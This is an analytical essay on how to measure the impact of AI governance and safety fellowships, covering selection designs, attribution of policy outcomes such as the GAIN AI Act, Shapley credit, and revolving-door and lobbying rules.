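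These are large effects. Only 31% of the 2007 applicants answered the survey (40% of alumni and 27% of the others), but the response rate did not jump at the cutoff, which is what matters for this method. The estimates apply to people near the cutoff and may not hold for the strongest applicants. The study also could not separate the programme's influence from the influence of becoming a teacher. A placement fellowship has the same problem, because a year in a Senate office may matter more than anything the organizer taught. Most of these applicants would not have gone into teaching without Teach For America, but it is doubtful that most finalists for an AI governance fellowship would stay out of the field without it.

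The design fails if committees don't follow their own scores. Heggeness and colleagues had intended to consider it for the NIH fellowships, but they found from staff interviews and award records that officials often passed over better-scored applications for ones that suited their institute's priorities. About one applicant in eight received a decision that didn't match the ranking. They concluded that there was no real cutoff, rejected an earlier study that had assumed one, and matched similar applicants instead. Matching can only account for characteristics in the records, so it is less convincing than a real cutoff would be.

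AI fellowships probably select people more as the NIH does than as Teach For America does, since mentors often have the final say. MATS received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 cohort. It seems to have used scores to choose roughly 600 of those applicants, at least for its main research track. Mentors then ranked the ones who had applied to work with them and made about 120 offers. Someone who only just made the 600 had little chance of an offer, so participation would rise only slightly at that cutoff, and an evaluator would need far more applicants than MATS has to detect an effect. The mentors' rankings had more influence on who got an offer, but each covers only a few people.

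### Drawing lots among equally ranked finalists

A committee can solve the selection problem by filling most places as usual and drawing lots for the rest among finalists it can't rank. Any earlier difference between the winners and losers is then due to chance, even in qualities that nobody recorded.

Kidd has objected that random selection would not suit MATS because its mentors are volunteers who insist on choosing the people they work with, a poor match would waste their time, and the most important results take six to eighteen months to appear. These are good reasons not to randomize a whole cohort, but they are weaker when the lottery covers only finalists whom the mentor rates equally. Committees probably can't rank applicants near the cutoff very well anyway. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior AI safety researchers and later rated them again. The change between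 ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 on a ten-point scale, so a difference of a few tenths of a point between two finalists means almost nothing.

A small lottery produces little evidence. If a programme drew lots for 20 places among 40 finalists, the margin of error on the gap between winners and losers would be 30 percentage points. Five such rounds would reduce it to 14. Losers can also join other fellowships, so the gap needs the same correction as in a near-miss comparison. Applicants should know about the lottery before they apply, since some would rather not let a draw decide their career.

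An organizer at ML4Good, which runs short AI safety courses, raised a different objection to every method based on borderline applicants. Most of a programme's value may come from its best two or three participants, and these methods don't compare them with anyone. Thomas-Walters replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. The founding of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, supports both views. Its founder, Marius Hobbhahn, had been preparing for AI safety work since 2015, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, and would surely have been in the field without MATS. Yet he has said that Apollo would not exist without MATS. If so, the programme greatly changed what he did in the field but not whether he entered it. A comparison of who works in the field would miss this effect, so an organizer who suspects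 such cases should investigate them one at a time.

### Whether repeat fellowships are waste

*Where do AI safety fellows go* started a dispute over whether repeat fellowships are inefficient. The answer depends on what the second one adds. The case against a second fellowship is that it requires another stipend and more of a supervisor's time, and gives someone who has already had three months of training a place that could have gone to one of many newcomers. Needing a second fellowship also suggests that the first did not make the person employable.

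However, one reader replied that some people may need more than three months to change careers. Another, who had applied to several programmes, thought GovAI and MATS expected more prior knowledge than Pivotal, ERA or Talos. Catherine, whose career history appears in the Coefficient Giving post, followed this order. She spent a summer on the ERA fellowship, then did GovAI's, which she found more helpful, and then applied to Open Philanthropy as a graduating student. ERA may have got her into GovAI, or GovAI might have taken her anyway.

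Either side could be right, depending on numbers that nobody has. Suppose a first fellowship raises a person's chance of working in the field from 20% to 45%, and a second raises it to 60%. A place would then add 25 points for a newcomer but only 15 for someone returning, so the newcomer should get it. But if the first fellowship raises the chance only to 25% and the second raises it to 60%, most of the benefit comes from finishing both, and turning people away after one would waste the money already spent on them.

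A fair test of a second fellowship would compare people who won one with people who narrowly missed one, all of whom had already done a first. Simply comparing people who did two fellowships with people who did one would make the second look useless or even harmful, because those who found a job after the first had no reason to apply for another. Clay's data don't include rejected applicants. Even if they did, comparing the 72 people known to have done a later fellowship with 72 near-misses would give a margin of error of about 16 points, wider than the 15-point gain in the first of these examples.

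## Crediting a policy outcome to one person

Even when an organizer has shown that a fellowship put someone into a Senate office, they can't say what that person changed there. A bill lists its sponsors but not the aides who wrote the memos behind it. Offices expect their staff to keep internal arguments private, and the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request records from federal agencies, does not cover Congress.

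The host office sets a fellow's duties, so they can't be inferred from the title. The American Political Science Association sends fellows to Congress, and its *Congressional Fellowship Placements* lists duties ranging from researching an issue to developing legislation, depending on the office's needs. One fellow may draft most of a bill while another with the same title spends the year on briefing notes.

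Even an aide who drafted a bill was probably one of many people pushing for it, and the result may come long after a twelve-month placement ends. These problems all arise with a 2025 bill on chip exports that a Horizon fellow may or may not have helped write.

### Senator Banks and the GAIN AI Act

Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, sits on the Senate committee that oversees export controls, and his office hosted a Horizon fellow. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025. The Congressional Record (2025) has the full text under 2 September, as an amendment that Banks and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, submitted to the annual defence bill.

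Under the bill, a company that wanted to sell advanced AI chips in China or another country under an American arms embargo would first have had to offer them to American buyers on the same terms, wait at least 15 business days for replies, and give those buyers preference. It would also have had to certify that it had no backlog of American orders and was not offering foreign customers better prices. The Commerce Department would have had to refuse a licence to any company that did not certify all this.

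According to the Examiner, Banks's office had written letters with Warren's office about the chipmaker Nvidia's relationship with China before drafting the bill, while it was hosting the fellow. The office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and that fellows' work is "entirely driven by their host organization". This doesn't rule out a large role, because a fellow who is told to find a way of keeping chips out of China can have a lot of influence while following that instruction.

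The bill did not become law. Roger Wicker, who chairs the Armed Services Committee, put it into a package of amendments to the defence bill. By late September David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, was urging Senate Republicans to drop it, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The Senate passed it anyway as part of the defence bill, but the House version did not contain it (Nextgov/FCW, *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips*, 2025). In November Banks introduced a stand-alone version with Warren and four other senators from both parties (U.S. Senate, 2025). In December lawmakers left the measure out of the final defence bill. TTNews' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* describes the outcome as a win for Nvidia, which had opposed the bill along with the White House, and a loss for Microsoft and Amazon, which had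 supported it.

Part of GAIN AI may have survived in a regulation. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began case-by-case review of applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires exporters to certify that US supply is sufficient. Banks said in March that the department had "incorporated much of GAIN AI" into it, according to *Senator Banks Speaks at Hill and Valley Forum on AI Race* (2026), a release from his office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) instead presents the rule as following President Trump's announcement, on 8 December 2025, that the United States would allow such sales.

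The rule also conflicts with the bill's opening statement of policy, which called for refusing export licences for the most powerful chips. The statement set the threshold at a processing score of 4,800, and the H200 is well above that. Anyone who credits the fellow with the rule therefore has to decide whether it was a partial success for the bill's supporters or mostly a defeat.

Senator Banks then tried again, announcing in July 2026 in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) that the next Senate defence bill would include a successor. It would keep the most advanced chips out of countries of concern for 18 months. Before licensing sales of less advanced chips, Commerce would have to certify to Congress that the exports would not reduce American supply. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose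 approval the plan needed agreed to attach it to the final defence bill. Congress still has to pass that bill, though it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

An outcome report written in November 2025 could have listed the GAIN AI Act as a success in the Senate, but a report written two months later would have had to list it as a failure. A version with a different name and partly different contents may become law by early 2027, about 15 months after the original amendment.

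### Testing a specific claim

Process tracing is a method for explaining a single event. The evaluator states a precise claim, works out what evidence would exist if it were true, and looks for that evidence. "The fellow influenced the GAIN AI Act" is too vague to test, but an evaluator could test whether the fellow came up with the act's rule that American buyers get first refusal.

If this claim is true, the fellow must have worked in the office before it settled on the idea. The Examiner reports that the fellow worked there when the office wrote the letters about Nvidia, but does not say whether they were still there during the drafting. The idea must also be missing from earlier documents. If a large chip buyer had sent the office the same proposal before the fellow arrived, the claim would be false. Political scientists call these hoop tests, which a claim must pass to survive, though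 passing one proves little.

Other evidence, called a "smoking gun", would be very unlikely to exist unless the claim were true. One example would be an email in which the fellow proposes the first-refusal rule, dated before any other version of it. Another would be a request, in the fellow's words, to the Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn senators' ideas into legal text.

The strength of a piece of evidence depends on how much likelier it is if the claim is true than if it is false. In symbols, with odds meaning the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false,

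odds after = odds before × P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false)

Suppose an evaluator first gives the claim a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. This figure and the others in the table are invented.

| Evidence | Chance of finding it if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Probability after finding it | Probability after looking and not finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fellow was in the office during the drafting | 100% | 80% | 24% | 0% |
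| An email from the fellow contains the earliest version of the rule | 30% | 1% | 88% | 15% |
| The office declines to comment | 90% | 90% | 20% | 20% |

Finding the email would nearly settle the matter, but not finding it would change little, since the fellow might have made the suggestion aloud. The office's silence isn't evidence either way, because Senate offices rarely discuss what individual aides did. But a sceptic who started at 2% would reach only 38% after seeing the email, so evaluators should publish their starting probability.

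The evidence that would settle the fellow's part is easy to list:

- the dates of the placement, which Horizon has, and the date when drafting began
- the fellow's list of assignments, to show whether export controls were among them
- the office's request to the Legislative Counsel and the first draft that came back
- memos on chip exports that Banks's or Warren's staff wrote before the fellow arrived
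- any draft language that companies or advocacy groups sent to either office
- separate accounts from the aides in both offices who negotiated the text.

An outsider can't get most of this. A senator's office files are the senator's own property, so the evaluator needs Banks's permission or a leak. The Commerce Department must answer records requests, and its files could help show where the supply condition in the H200 rule came from, though agencies may withhold internal deliberations.

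### Listing the other causes

Contribution analysis, which John Mayne developed, is useful when nobody expects to find a single cause. The evaluator writes out each step by which the fellow's work could have led to the outcome, collects the evidence for that step, and lists what else could explain it. The evaluator then judges whether the fellow was one of the causes, and how important.

| Step | What is public | What else could explain it |
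|---|---|---|
| The fellow works on chip exports for Banks | The fellow's presence in the office | Another aide may have handled the subject |
| The office uses the fellow's work in the bill | Nothing | Banks's own views, Warren's staff, outside proposals |
| The Senate passes the measure | It passed as part of the defence bill | Wicker's support, sponsors from both parties, backing from Microsoft and Amazon |
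| Congress enacts it | Congress left it out | Nvidia and the White House opposed it |
| Commerce adopts a similar condition | Banks says it did | Trump's decision to allow the sales, officials' own worries about supply |

The case for the fellow's influence fails at the second step because no public evidence supports that step. Evidence of what happened later in the Senate can't make up for this.

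The table also leaves out many people who were working on the same problem. TechCongress, a nonprofit that places technologists in Congress, had 14 fellows in its 2025 class. According to its *Where They're Serving*, one worked on export controls for the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another on semiconductors and export controls for the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The Examiner mentions two more Horizon fellows, one who supported export controls work at the Foreign Affairs Committee and one who researched export controls at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which wrote the H200 rule. The reasoning that links Banks's fellow to the bill would also credit this last fellow with the rule, on just as little evidence.

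Contribution analysis is easy to abuse, since an evaluator who wants a flattering answer can usually write a plausible chain of steps. It works better if the evaluator applies the stricter tests of process tracing to the weakest step. Here that would mean looking for the fellow's drafts before studying the politics of the defence bill.

### Whom to interview

Nearly everyone who knows what happened has a reason to distort the story. Banks presumably wants credit as the author. The fellow may want to list the bill on a CV, or may prefer to stay out of the newspapers. Horizon benefits if donors think its fellows are influential, but also if journalists think they simply do as their offices ask. A lobbyist for Nvidia might be happy to describe the bill as the work of activists.

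The best witnesses are people who saw the drafting and have no stake in who gets credit, such as an aide who has since left politics or a committee lawyer who handled the amendment along with hundreds of others. If none of them will talk, the evaluator can interview people with conflicting interests and look for points on which they agree. An account is especially convincing when it goes against the speaker's interest. If the aide who would otherwise get the credit says the first-refusal rule was the fellow's idea, that is stronger evidence than the same statement from Horizon.

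The evaluator should ask interviewees where the rule came from before mentioning the fellow, because people tend to find a role for anyone named in the question. Interviewing people separately also stops one from adopting another's version. The interviews are better done within months, while people can still check their calendars and messages.

### Counterfactual credit and the Shapley value

Even if all this work showed that the fellow wrote the first-refusal rule, the rule might have been in the bill anyway, because other people could have supplied it. Two common ways to assign credit in such a case give different answers.

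In a simplified case, a bill passes if a senator takes it up and either a fellow or an advocacy group drafts it. All three take part, and the bill passes. A party's counterfactual credit is what would have been lost without that party. The bill would not have passed without the senator, so the senator's credit is 1. It would have passed without the fellow, because the group would have drafted it, so the fellow's credit is 0. The group's credit is 0 for the same reason.

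Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide the gains of cooperation. Applied to a bill, the calculation covers every order in which the contributors could join one at a time. In each order, the contributor whose arrival first makes the bill possible gets the credit, and each contributor's share is their average credit across all the orders.

| Order of joining | Who makes the bill possible |
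|---|---|
| Senator, fellow, group | Fellow |
| Senator, group, fellow | Group |
| Fellow, senator, group | Senator |
| Group, senator, fellow | Senator |
| Fellow, group, senator | Senator |
| Group, fellow, senator | Senator |

The senator gets 4/6, or 2/3, and the fellow and the group get 1/6 each.

The counterfactual answer is the right one for a decision about the fellow alone. A year's placement costs Horizon about $150,000 in salary and stipends. If the bill is worth $3 million to a funder, a sixth of that is $500,000, and the placement looks like a bargain. But if the group is certain to draft the bill without the fellow, the $150,000 buys nothing toward this bill.

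Counterfactual credit can mislead a funder who supports both the fellow and the group. Each has a credit of 0, so the funder might cut both, and then there would be no bill. To avoid this, the funder needs to consider what would happen if both were absent.

The Shapley value is more useful for reporting, when several organisations want to describe their part in the same success, because its shares always add up to one bill. Counterfactual credits can add up to more. If there were no advocacy group, the senator and the fellow would each be indispensable, so each could claim the entire bill under counterfactual credit, while the Shapley value would give them half each.

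In practice nobody is certain that the group would have stepped in. If p is the chance that someone else would have supplied the same text in time, the fellow's expected counterfactual credit is 1 − p, or 0.3 when p is 70%. An evaluator can estimate p by asking the group whether it had a draft ready. For GAIN, which had many powerful supporters, p was probably high.

More awkwardly, the Shapley value depends on which parties the evaluator lists. If k parties could each have drafted the bill, the senator's share is k/(k + 1) and each drafter's is 1/(k(k + 1)). With two drafters, the fellow gets 1/6. Adding Warren's office and Microsoft would make four, and the fellow's share would fall to 1/20 for the same work. The evaluator also has to guess whether the bill would have passed with each combination of parties, which means 8 guesses for three parties and 1,024 for ten.

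### When one fellow could matter a great deal

A fellow's counterfactual credit is highest when nobody else would have done the work. Congress has so few AI specialists that this must sometimes happen. Representative Moran, who is hiring what appears to be the first House aide to work only on AI, told Irwin that other offices assign AI to someone who also handles several other subjects. Eight of the 14 TechCongress fellows had AI in their portfolio, and all eight also covered something else, which fits Moran's description.

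In such an office, a fellow may be the only person who can tell whether a company's technical objection to a bill is sound. Committee staff prepare briefings for their committee's members, and each member's own staff interpret them. A member who isn't on the committee gets less help, so the fellow's advice could strongly affect how that member votes or which bills they sponsor.

A specialist in Moran's office may not have much effect on the law. Moran sits on the tax and ethics committees, and on the China committee, which cannot amend bills or send them to the floor. The offices where specialists are rarest often have the least power over major AI legislation.

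Before hiring a dedicated AI fellow, Moran also introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act and co-sponsored the Kill Switch Act, which would require leading AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their models. A member can evidently introduce an AI bill without a specialist on staff. A specialist might still change a bill's contents, for instance by writing a definition of "dangerous capability" that companies can't easily avoid, and it would be useful for evaluators to look for such changes.

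Credit also depends on whether the question is about the placement or the person who filled it. In *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* (2021), a fellowship organizer said that 865 technologists had applied to its programmes over the previous year, some willing to take six-figure pay cuts. With that many candidates, a runner-up could probably have done much of what the chosen fellow did. The programme might then deserve a good deal of credit for putting a technologist in the office, and the alumnus little.

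A single fellow is most likely to matter when the member already wants to act and sits on the right committee, the subject is technical, and no lobbyist has offered a draft. A reporting requirement in a little-known bill might meet all these conditions. The GAIN AI Act met the first two at best, since some of the world's largest companies were lobbying on both sides. A fellow who stays on as staff has more chances to make a difference. According to TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025), 35 of 130 fellows placed in Congress became full-time staff. One of the newest fellows will advise a senator on AI and export controls, among other things, and may still be in Congress when the next chip bill comes up.

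### What an organizer can claim

The wording of a claim should match the evidence for it. The Examiner quotes the head of the RAND Corporation, a large think tank, telling staff in 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls. "Informed" could mean anything from contributing a footnote to supplying the central idea. The claims in this table are more specific.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Public evidence on Banks's fellow |
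|---|---|---|
| A fellow worked in the office that introduced the bill | Dates of the placement and the bill | A press report, without exact dates |
| A fellow worked on the bill | Confirmation from the supervisor | None |
| A fellow proposed or drafted a particular provision | A dated draft, or matching accounts from independent witnesses | None |
| The provision would not exist without the fellow | All of the above, and good reason to think nobody else would have supplied it | None |

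Organizers will rarely be able to make the last claim honestly, but many could make the second or third if they collected the evidence in time. Before a placement ends, they can ask the fellow and the supervisor, separately, to write a page on what the fellow worked on, who else was involved and what the office would have done without the fellow. They can keep the pages private until the office agrees to publication, and check a year or two later what became of each piece of work.

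Organizers also need a rule for choosing which cases to publish, or donors will see only the successes. They could report on every fellow's largest project, or on a random sample of projects. A useful sentence might read: "Of 40 placements, supervisors confirmed that 22 fellows drafted legislative or regulatory text, and six of those texts are now in force." Someone could check every number in it, and it would not imply that the six texts exist because of the fellowship. If another programme also trained a fellow who drafted one of the six texts, both reports should mention the overlap so that readers don't count the same text twice.

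The organizer should describe the outcome in the same words to donors and journalists. On the public evidence, Horizon could tell both groups that it placed a fellow with Senator Banks, that the senator's office directed the fellow's work, and that the office later introduced a chip-export bill, which passed the Senate but did not become law. Horizon would need the office's confirmation to say that the fellow worked on the bill.

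## Following alumni into AI companies and lobbying, and judging the conflict of interest

An organizer who can show that a fellow drafted part of a bill will soon face questions about the fellow's other employers. Journalists and watchdogs usually raise these as a worry about the revolving door, the movement of people between public office and the industry that the office oversees. They often mix up three different moves:

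- Someone leaves an AI company and enters government through a fellowship. Lazzaro's *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (2023), a Fortune newsletter that summarises a Politico investigation, mentions a fellow in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office who had worked at OpenAI immediately before.
- Someone goes straight from a fellowship to a company, like a GovAI fellow who joins Google DeepMind when the three months end.
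- Someone goes from a fellowship into government and later to a company. Leila, the invented chip designer, did this when she left the Commerce Department for an AI developer.

Going straight from a fellowship to a company is not a revolving-door move, because the person has held no public office and so has no official contacts or inside knowledge to bring to the company. A donor who wanted more civil servants may be disappointed with the programme's results, but that doesn't make the move a conflict of interest.

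### Calculating an exit rate

A list of alumni's current employers doesn't show how many left government for AI companies. Suppose 50 of a programme's 100 alumni entered government at some point, and ten alumni now work at AI companies. If all ten worked in government first, the exit rate is 10 in 50, or 20%. If eight of them went to the companies directly, it is 2 in 50, or 4%. The list looks the same in both cases, so a critic who uses it to claim that a fifth of the programme's officials left for the industry could be overstating the rate.

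An exit rate, like a retention rate, needs a fixed period. Counting only alumni who work at a company now misses, for example, someone who left the Commerce Department for OpenAI, stayed eighteen months and then moved to a think tank. It is better to count everyone who took a company job within, say, two years of leaving government.

Moves into government need their own figure, the share of the 50 who had worked at an AI company shortly before they entered. Someone who leaves a company, spends a year in a Senate office and returns to the same company belongs in both figures and on a separate line, because they may have kept shares in the company or an understanding that they could have their old job back.

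### Fellows at AI companies

Clay's figure for company employment is the only one that covers several programmes. It shows that 4.5% of the people, or around 30 of 647, worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. It does not show which of them had been in government first or which programmes they came from. The five programmes closest to AI governance account for 343 of the profiles, and MATS and the other programmes account for the rest. The share of those 343 people who worked in these company jobs could therefore be anywhere from zero to almost 9%. Company employees are probably also easier to find on LinkedIn than civil servants, which would make 4.5% too high as a share of all alumni.

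When a reader asked for a breakdown by company and role, Clay offered to look again. The profiles include job dates, so anyone with access to the dataset could sort 30 careers by route in an afternoon, and it would be worth doing.

GovAI, ERA and IAPS have named a few companies that alumni have joined, including Google DeepMind and Anthropic. All three run research fellowships, so these alumni may well have gone directly to the companies. The exit rate matters most for Horizon, which places many fellows in government, but Horizon has not published one.

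### Counts of former officials

Fellowships publish little about their alumni, so researchers may turn to numbers about other people. The most detailed of these cover former Biden officials and come from the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that wants the next Democratic administration to avoid hiring from the AI industry. Its *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) listed 98 former senior staff at the start of August. Nine days later, its *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) put the total at over 100, with 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic, 9 at Meta and 3 at Palantir.

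Those four companies account for only about half of the list, because the group also counts chipmakers, venture capital firms that invest heavily in AI start-ups, and consulting firms with clients in the industry as AI companies. The jobs also vary. One official who helped set up an AI task force at the Department of Homeland Security now runs Anthropic's work with civilian federal agencies, and a former State Department official manages a child-safety project at Meta. Many of the people on the list would not count as holding company policy roles under the categories set out earlier.

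The tracker doesn't include the total number of senior Biden officials or the number who went to banks, universities and law firms, so a reader can't tell whether the AI industry hired an unusual share. The change of administration in January 2025 also put most political appointees out of work at once. The Revolving Door Project acknowledges that cuts to the civil service pushed out some people who had planned to stay, but argues that they could have found jobs outside AI.

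AI companies have also recruited from President Trump's administrations. OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll for a new national security role two months after he stepped down as Army secretary (Carter, 2026, *OpenAI hires ex-Army Secretary Dan Driscoll two months after Pentagon exit*). It also hired Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, to lead a new policy team (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*). Anthropic chose Chris Liddell, a deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term, for its board (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term*).

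Liddell joined the board five years after that term ended, by which time many of his contacts had presumably moved on, whereas Driscoll's contacts are recent. Financial News (2026) reports that academics and policy experts worry about how such hiring will affect future regulation, and the worry seems most reasonable for people who have just left government.

Lobbying spending is the other figure that often appears beside these names. The Project On Government Oversight, a nonprofit that investigates waste and conflicts of interest in Washington, puts the combined federal lobbying of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 22% from the second (*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*). The three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it this year. Most of that money has no connection with fellowship alumni.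 OpenAI's newest in-house lobbyists, for instance, came from Meta, TikTok and Google (Bloomberg Tax, *OpenAI Lobbying Hires Show Industry's All-Out Influence Approach*, 2026).

None of these three sources counts fellows. The tracker covers senior Biden staff, the news stories cover prominent Trump officials, and POGO adds up spending. They show that AI companies want people who know government and are spending more to influence it, so former fellows probably get offers, but they can't show how many accept.

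### Using lobbying disclosures

A tracker can check for itself whether any alumni have become registered lobbyists. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires lobbying firms, and companies with their own lobbyists, to register with Congress and file quarterly reports. Each report gives a dollar amount, the issues and often the bills, the chambers and agencies contacted, and the names of the lobbyists who worked on each issue. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) used these reports to show that Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter and lobbied both chambers of Congress, the White House and the Commerce Department on subjects including export controls.

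For a list of 200 alumni, the work goes roughly like this:

1. Search the public database for each name, including nicknames and former surnames.
2. Open the form on which the employer first listed the person as a lobbyist. It asks for certain government positions held in the previous 20 years.
3. Read the later reports to see whether the person lobbied the chamber or agency that contained their host office.
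4. Repeat the search after each filing deadline, which falls on the 20th of January, April, July and October.

The second step is less useful for agency fellows. Lobbyists must list past work as congressional staff or in any role that does the same work, so a former Senate fellowship should appear even if a nonprofit paid the salary. They must also list past work as White House staff or as senior or political appointees in agencies, but not as ordinary civil servants, so a former fellow at the Bureau of Industry and Security could correctly leave the space blank.

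The reports do not name the officials a lobbyist met. A filing might show that an alumnus lobbied "the Senate" on export controls, but not whether that included the senator who hosted the fellowship.

Lobbying spending is easy to double-count. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic reported spending $3.53 million on federal lobbying, and outside firms reported receiving $1.54 million from Anthropic. A company's own total should already include what it pays outside firms, so adding the two figures would overstate its spending by almost half.

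Many company policy staff never appear in the database. An employer has to list someone only if that person makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least 20% of their working time for the employer on lobbying over a three-month period. Preparing for meetings counts towards the 20%. In a quarter of 480 working hours, a policy manager could spend 95 hours meeting Senate staff and preparing for those meetings without having to be listed. Testifying to a committee, commenting publicly on a proposed rule and answering an official's request for specific information don't count as lobbying contacts.

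The federal database also leaves out staff who write a company's safety policies, brief colleagues who lobby, or work on state or European law. If a search finds no alumni, an organizer can say that none is a registered federal lobbyist, but not that none works to influence policy for a company. The number of alumni in company policy roles, taken from profiles and a survey, matters more, with registered lobbyists listed beneath it.

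### Who has to wait before lobbying

Cooling-off rules stop some former officials from contacting their old colleagues on behalf of a new employer, but not from taking the job. Driscoll could join OpenAI at once, but for a year may not ask the Army for official action on the company's behalf. The rules generally allow Driscoll to advise OpenAI's other staff on how to approach the Army.

The main rules on lobbying after leaving government are in section 207 of the federal criminal code, and the Senate has added its own. Section 207 covers congressional staff only if they were paid at a rate of at least 75% of a member's salary for at least 60 days in their last year. Members have earned $174,000 since 2009, so the threshold is $130,500.

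| Former position | Main restriction | Does it cover a fellow whom a nonprofit pays? |
|---|---|---|
| House staff above the pay threshold | No lobbying of their former office or committee for one year | Almost certainly not, because the House does not pay them |
| Senate staff above the pay threshold | No lobbying of anyone in the Senate for one year | Almost certainly not, for the same reason |
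| Other Senate staff | Under Senate rules, no lobbying of their former senator's office or committee for one year | Yes, if they worked there full-time for more than 90 days in a year |
| Anyone in an executive agency | A permanent ban on representing others to the government in a specific case they worked on, such as a licence or contract | Yes, if they were on a formal detail to the agency |
| Senior agency officials | No seeking official action from their former agency for one year | Rarely, since few fellows are senior enough |

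The Senate requires fellows paid by outside organisations to agree in writing to follow its code of conduct if they stay longer than 90 days, and the code includes a one-year lobbying ban. The ban applies to former staff who become registered lobbyists or join an organisation that employs one to influence legislation. That covers a policy job at any large AI company, even if the person never registers as a lobbyist. But the Senate has little power over people who have left.

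The House has no such rule for lower-paid staff. A fellow could finish a year in a House office on Friday, join an AI company, and lobby the same office on Monday. A legislative assistant earning $90,000 could do the same.

The strictest rule for people leaving agencies, the permanent ban, covers specific cases but not general policy. Leila drafted a paragraph of an export rule at the Commerce Department. Because the rule applies to everybody, the ban does not stop her from lobbying her old colleagues about that paragraph. If she had worked on her new employer's application for an export licence, she could never represent the company in that case. Most of what AI governance fellows do is general policy, so the ban will seldom affect them.

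### The dispute over who pays fellows

The revolving-door debate is partly about who pays people while they still work in government. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. According to Lazzaro's summary of the findings, three senators who were leading the Senate's work on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow. Others worked at the Defense, State and Homeland Security departments. Critics feared that the network would steer Congress towards the long-term dangers of AI and away from rules that would restrain companies sooner.

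According to the Washington Examiner, Horizon started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, and Good Ventures gave it another $11.8 million in 2023. The Examiner describes both as organisations of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife. Moskovitz has invested in Anthropic, so a funder of people who work on AI policy has had a financial interest in an AI company.

Tim Stretton, who directs POGO's work on congressional oversight, told the newspaper that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress", which he called a conflict of interest. The Washington Examiner's later article *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) makes a similar charge about the Biden White House. It reports that Jason Matheny, then a senior adviser, used a little-known law to bring in staff with ties to a nonprofit funded by a major Anthropic investor,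 and that they pushed for policies Anthropic supported. That case concerns Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, not Horizon's fellows, so the two should be counted separately.

Lazzaro and the Washington Examiner both say the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to pay staff placed in Congress as well as in agencies. They seem to be wrong about Congress. The act's definition of a federal agency covers executive departments, the courts and a few legislative bodies such as the Library of Congress, but not the offices of members or committees. Congressional offices instead take fellows paid by outside organizations under House and Senate ethics rules. Under House guidance, an office should not give fellows duties that benefit their sponsor, apart from broadening the fellow's own knowledge.

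A fellow placed at an agency under the act must also stay out of matters in which they or the nonprofit that employs them has a financial interest. A donor who only believes in stricter export controls has no financial interest in them, so a fellow on that donor's grant can work on export controls every day. The law probably would not stop the fellow even if the donor owned shares in a company that would gain from stricter controls, because those shares belong to neither the fellow nor the nonprofit.

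Horizon replies that host offices direct the fellows' work, as it said about Banks's fellow, and that it does not screen candidates for ideology. A person close to the institute told the Examiner that fellows disagree about export controls and that some doubt the ideas of effective altruism, the philanthropic movement Moskovitz has identified with. Some fellows have published essays against heavy regulation of AI. At the time of the article, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

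The party split doesn't answer most of Horizon's critics, because they object to a particular view of AI risk that has supporters in both parties. Banks and Warren, for example, wrote the chip-export amendment together. The fellows' published disagreements are better evidence for Horizon, though some fellows' essays aren't enough to tell what the rest believe. It would help to know how many applicants with opposing views Horizon turns down, and at what stage.

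Stretton's description of fellows as the industry's staffers is also too simple, because AI companies don't all have the same interests. Nvidia, the industry's most important chip supplier, fought the amendment that came out of Banks's office, which is evidence against the suspicion that a fellow there was serving "the AI industry." The suspicion makes more sense when it concerns one company. Anthropic has lobbied on export controls, and a donor with a stake in Anthropic could gain if Congress adopted the company's position.

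A conflict of interest does not require misconduct. It exists if a reasonable person would wonder whether a fellow's funding affects their advice. By that standard, Horizon should disclose Moskovitz's investment wherever it lists its donors. Saying that fellows have changed their advice to suit a donor is a much stronger claim, and neither article gives an example.

### What connections are worth

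The best evidence that companies pay for access as well as expertise comes from a study of ordinary lobbyists. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) tracked the revenue of lobbyists who had worked for a US senator, before and after that senator left office. The senator's departure removes a connection but leaves the lobbyist's knowledge of Congress unchanged. Revenue fell by 24%, a drop that was immediate and lasting, and larger for lobbyists whose senators had been more senior.

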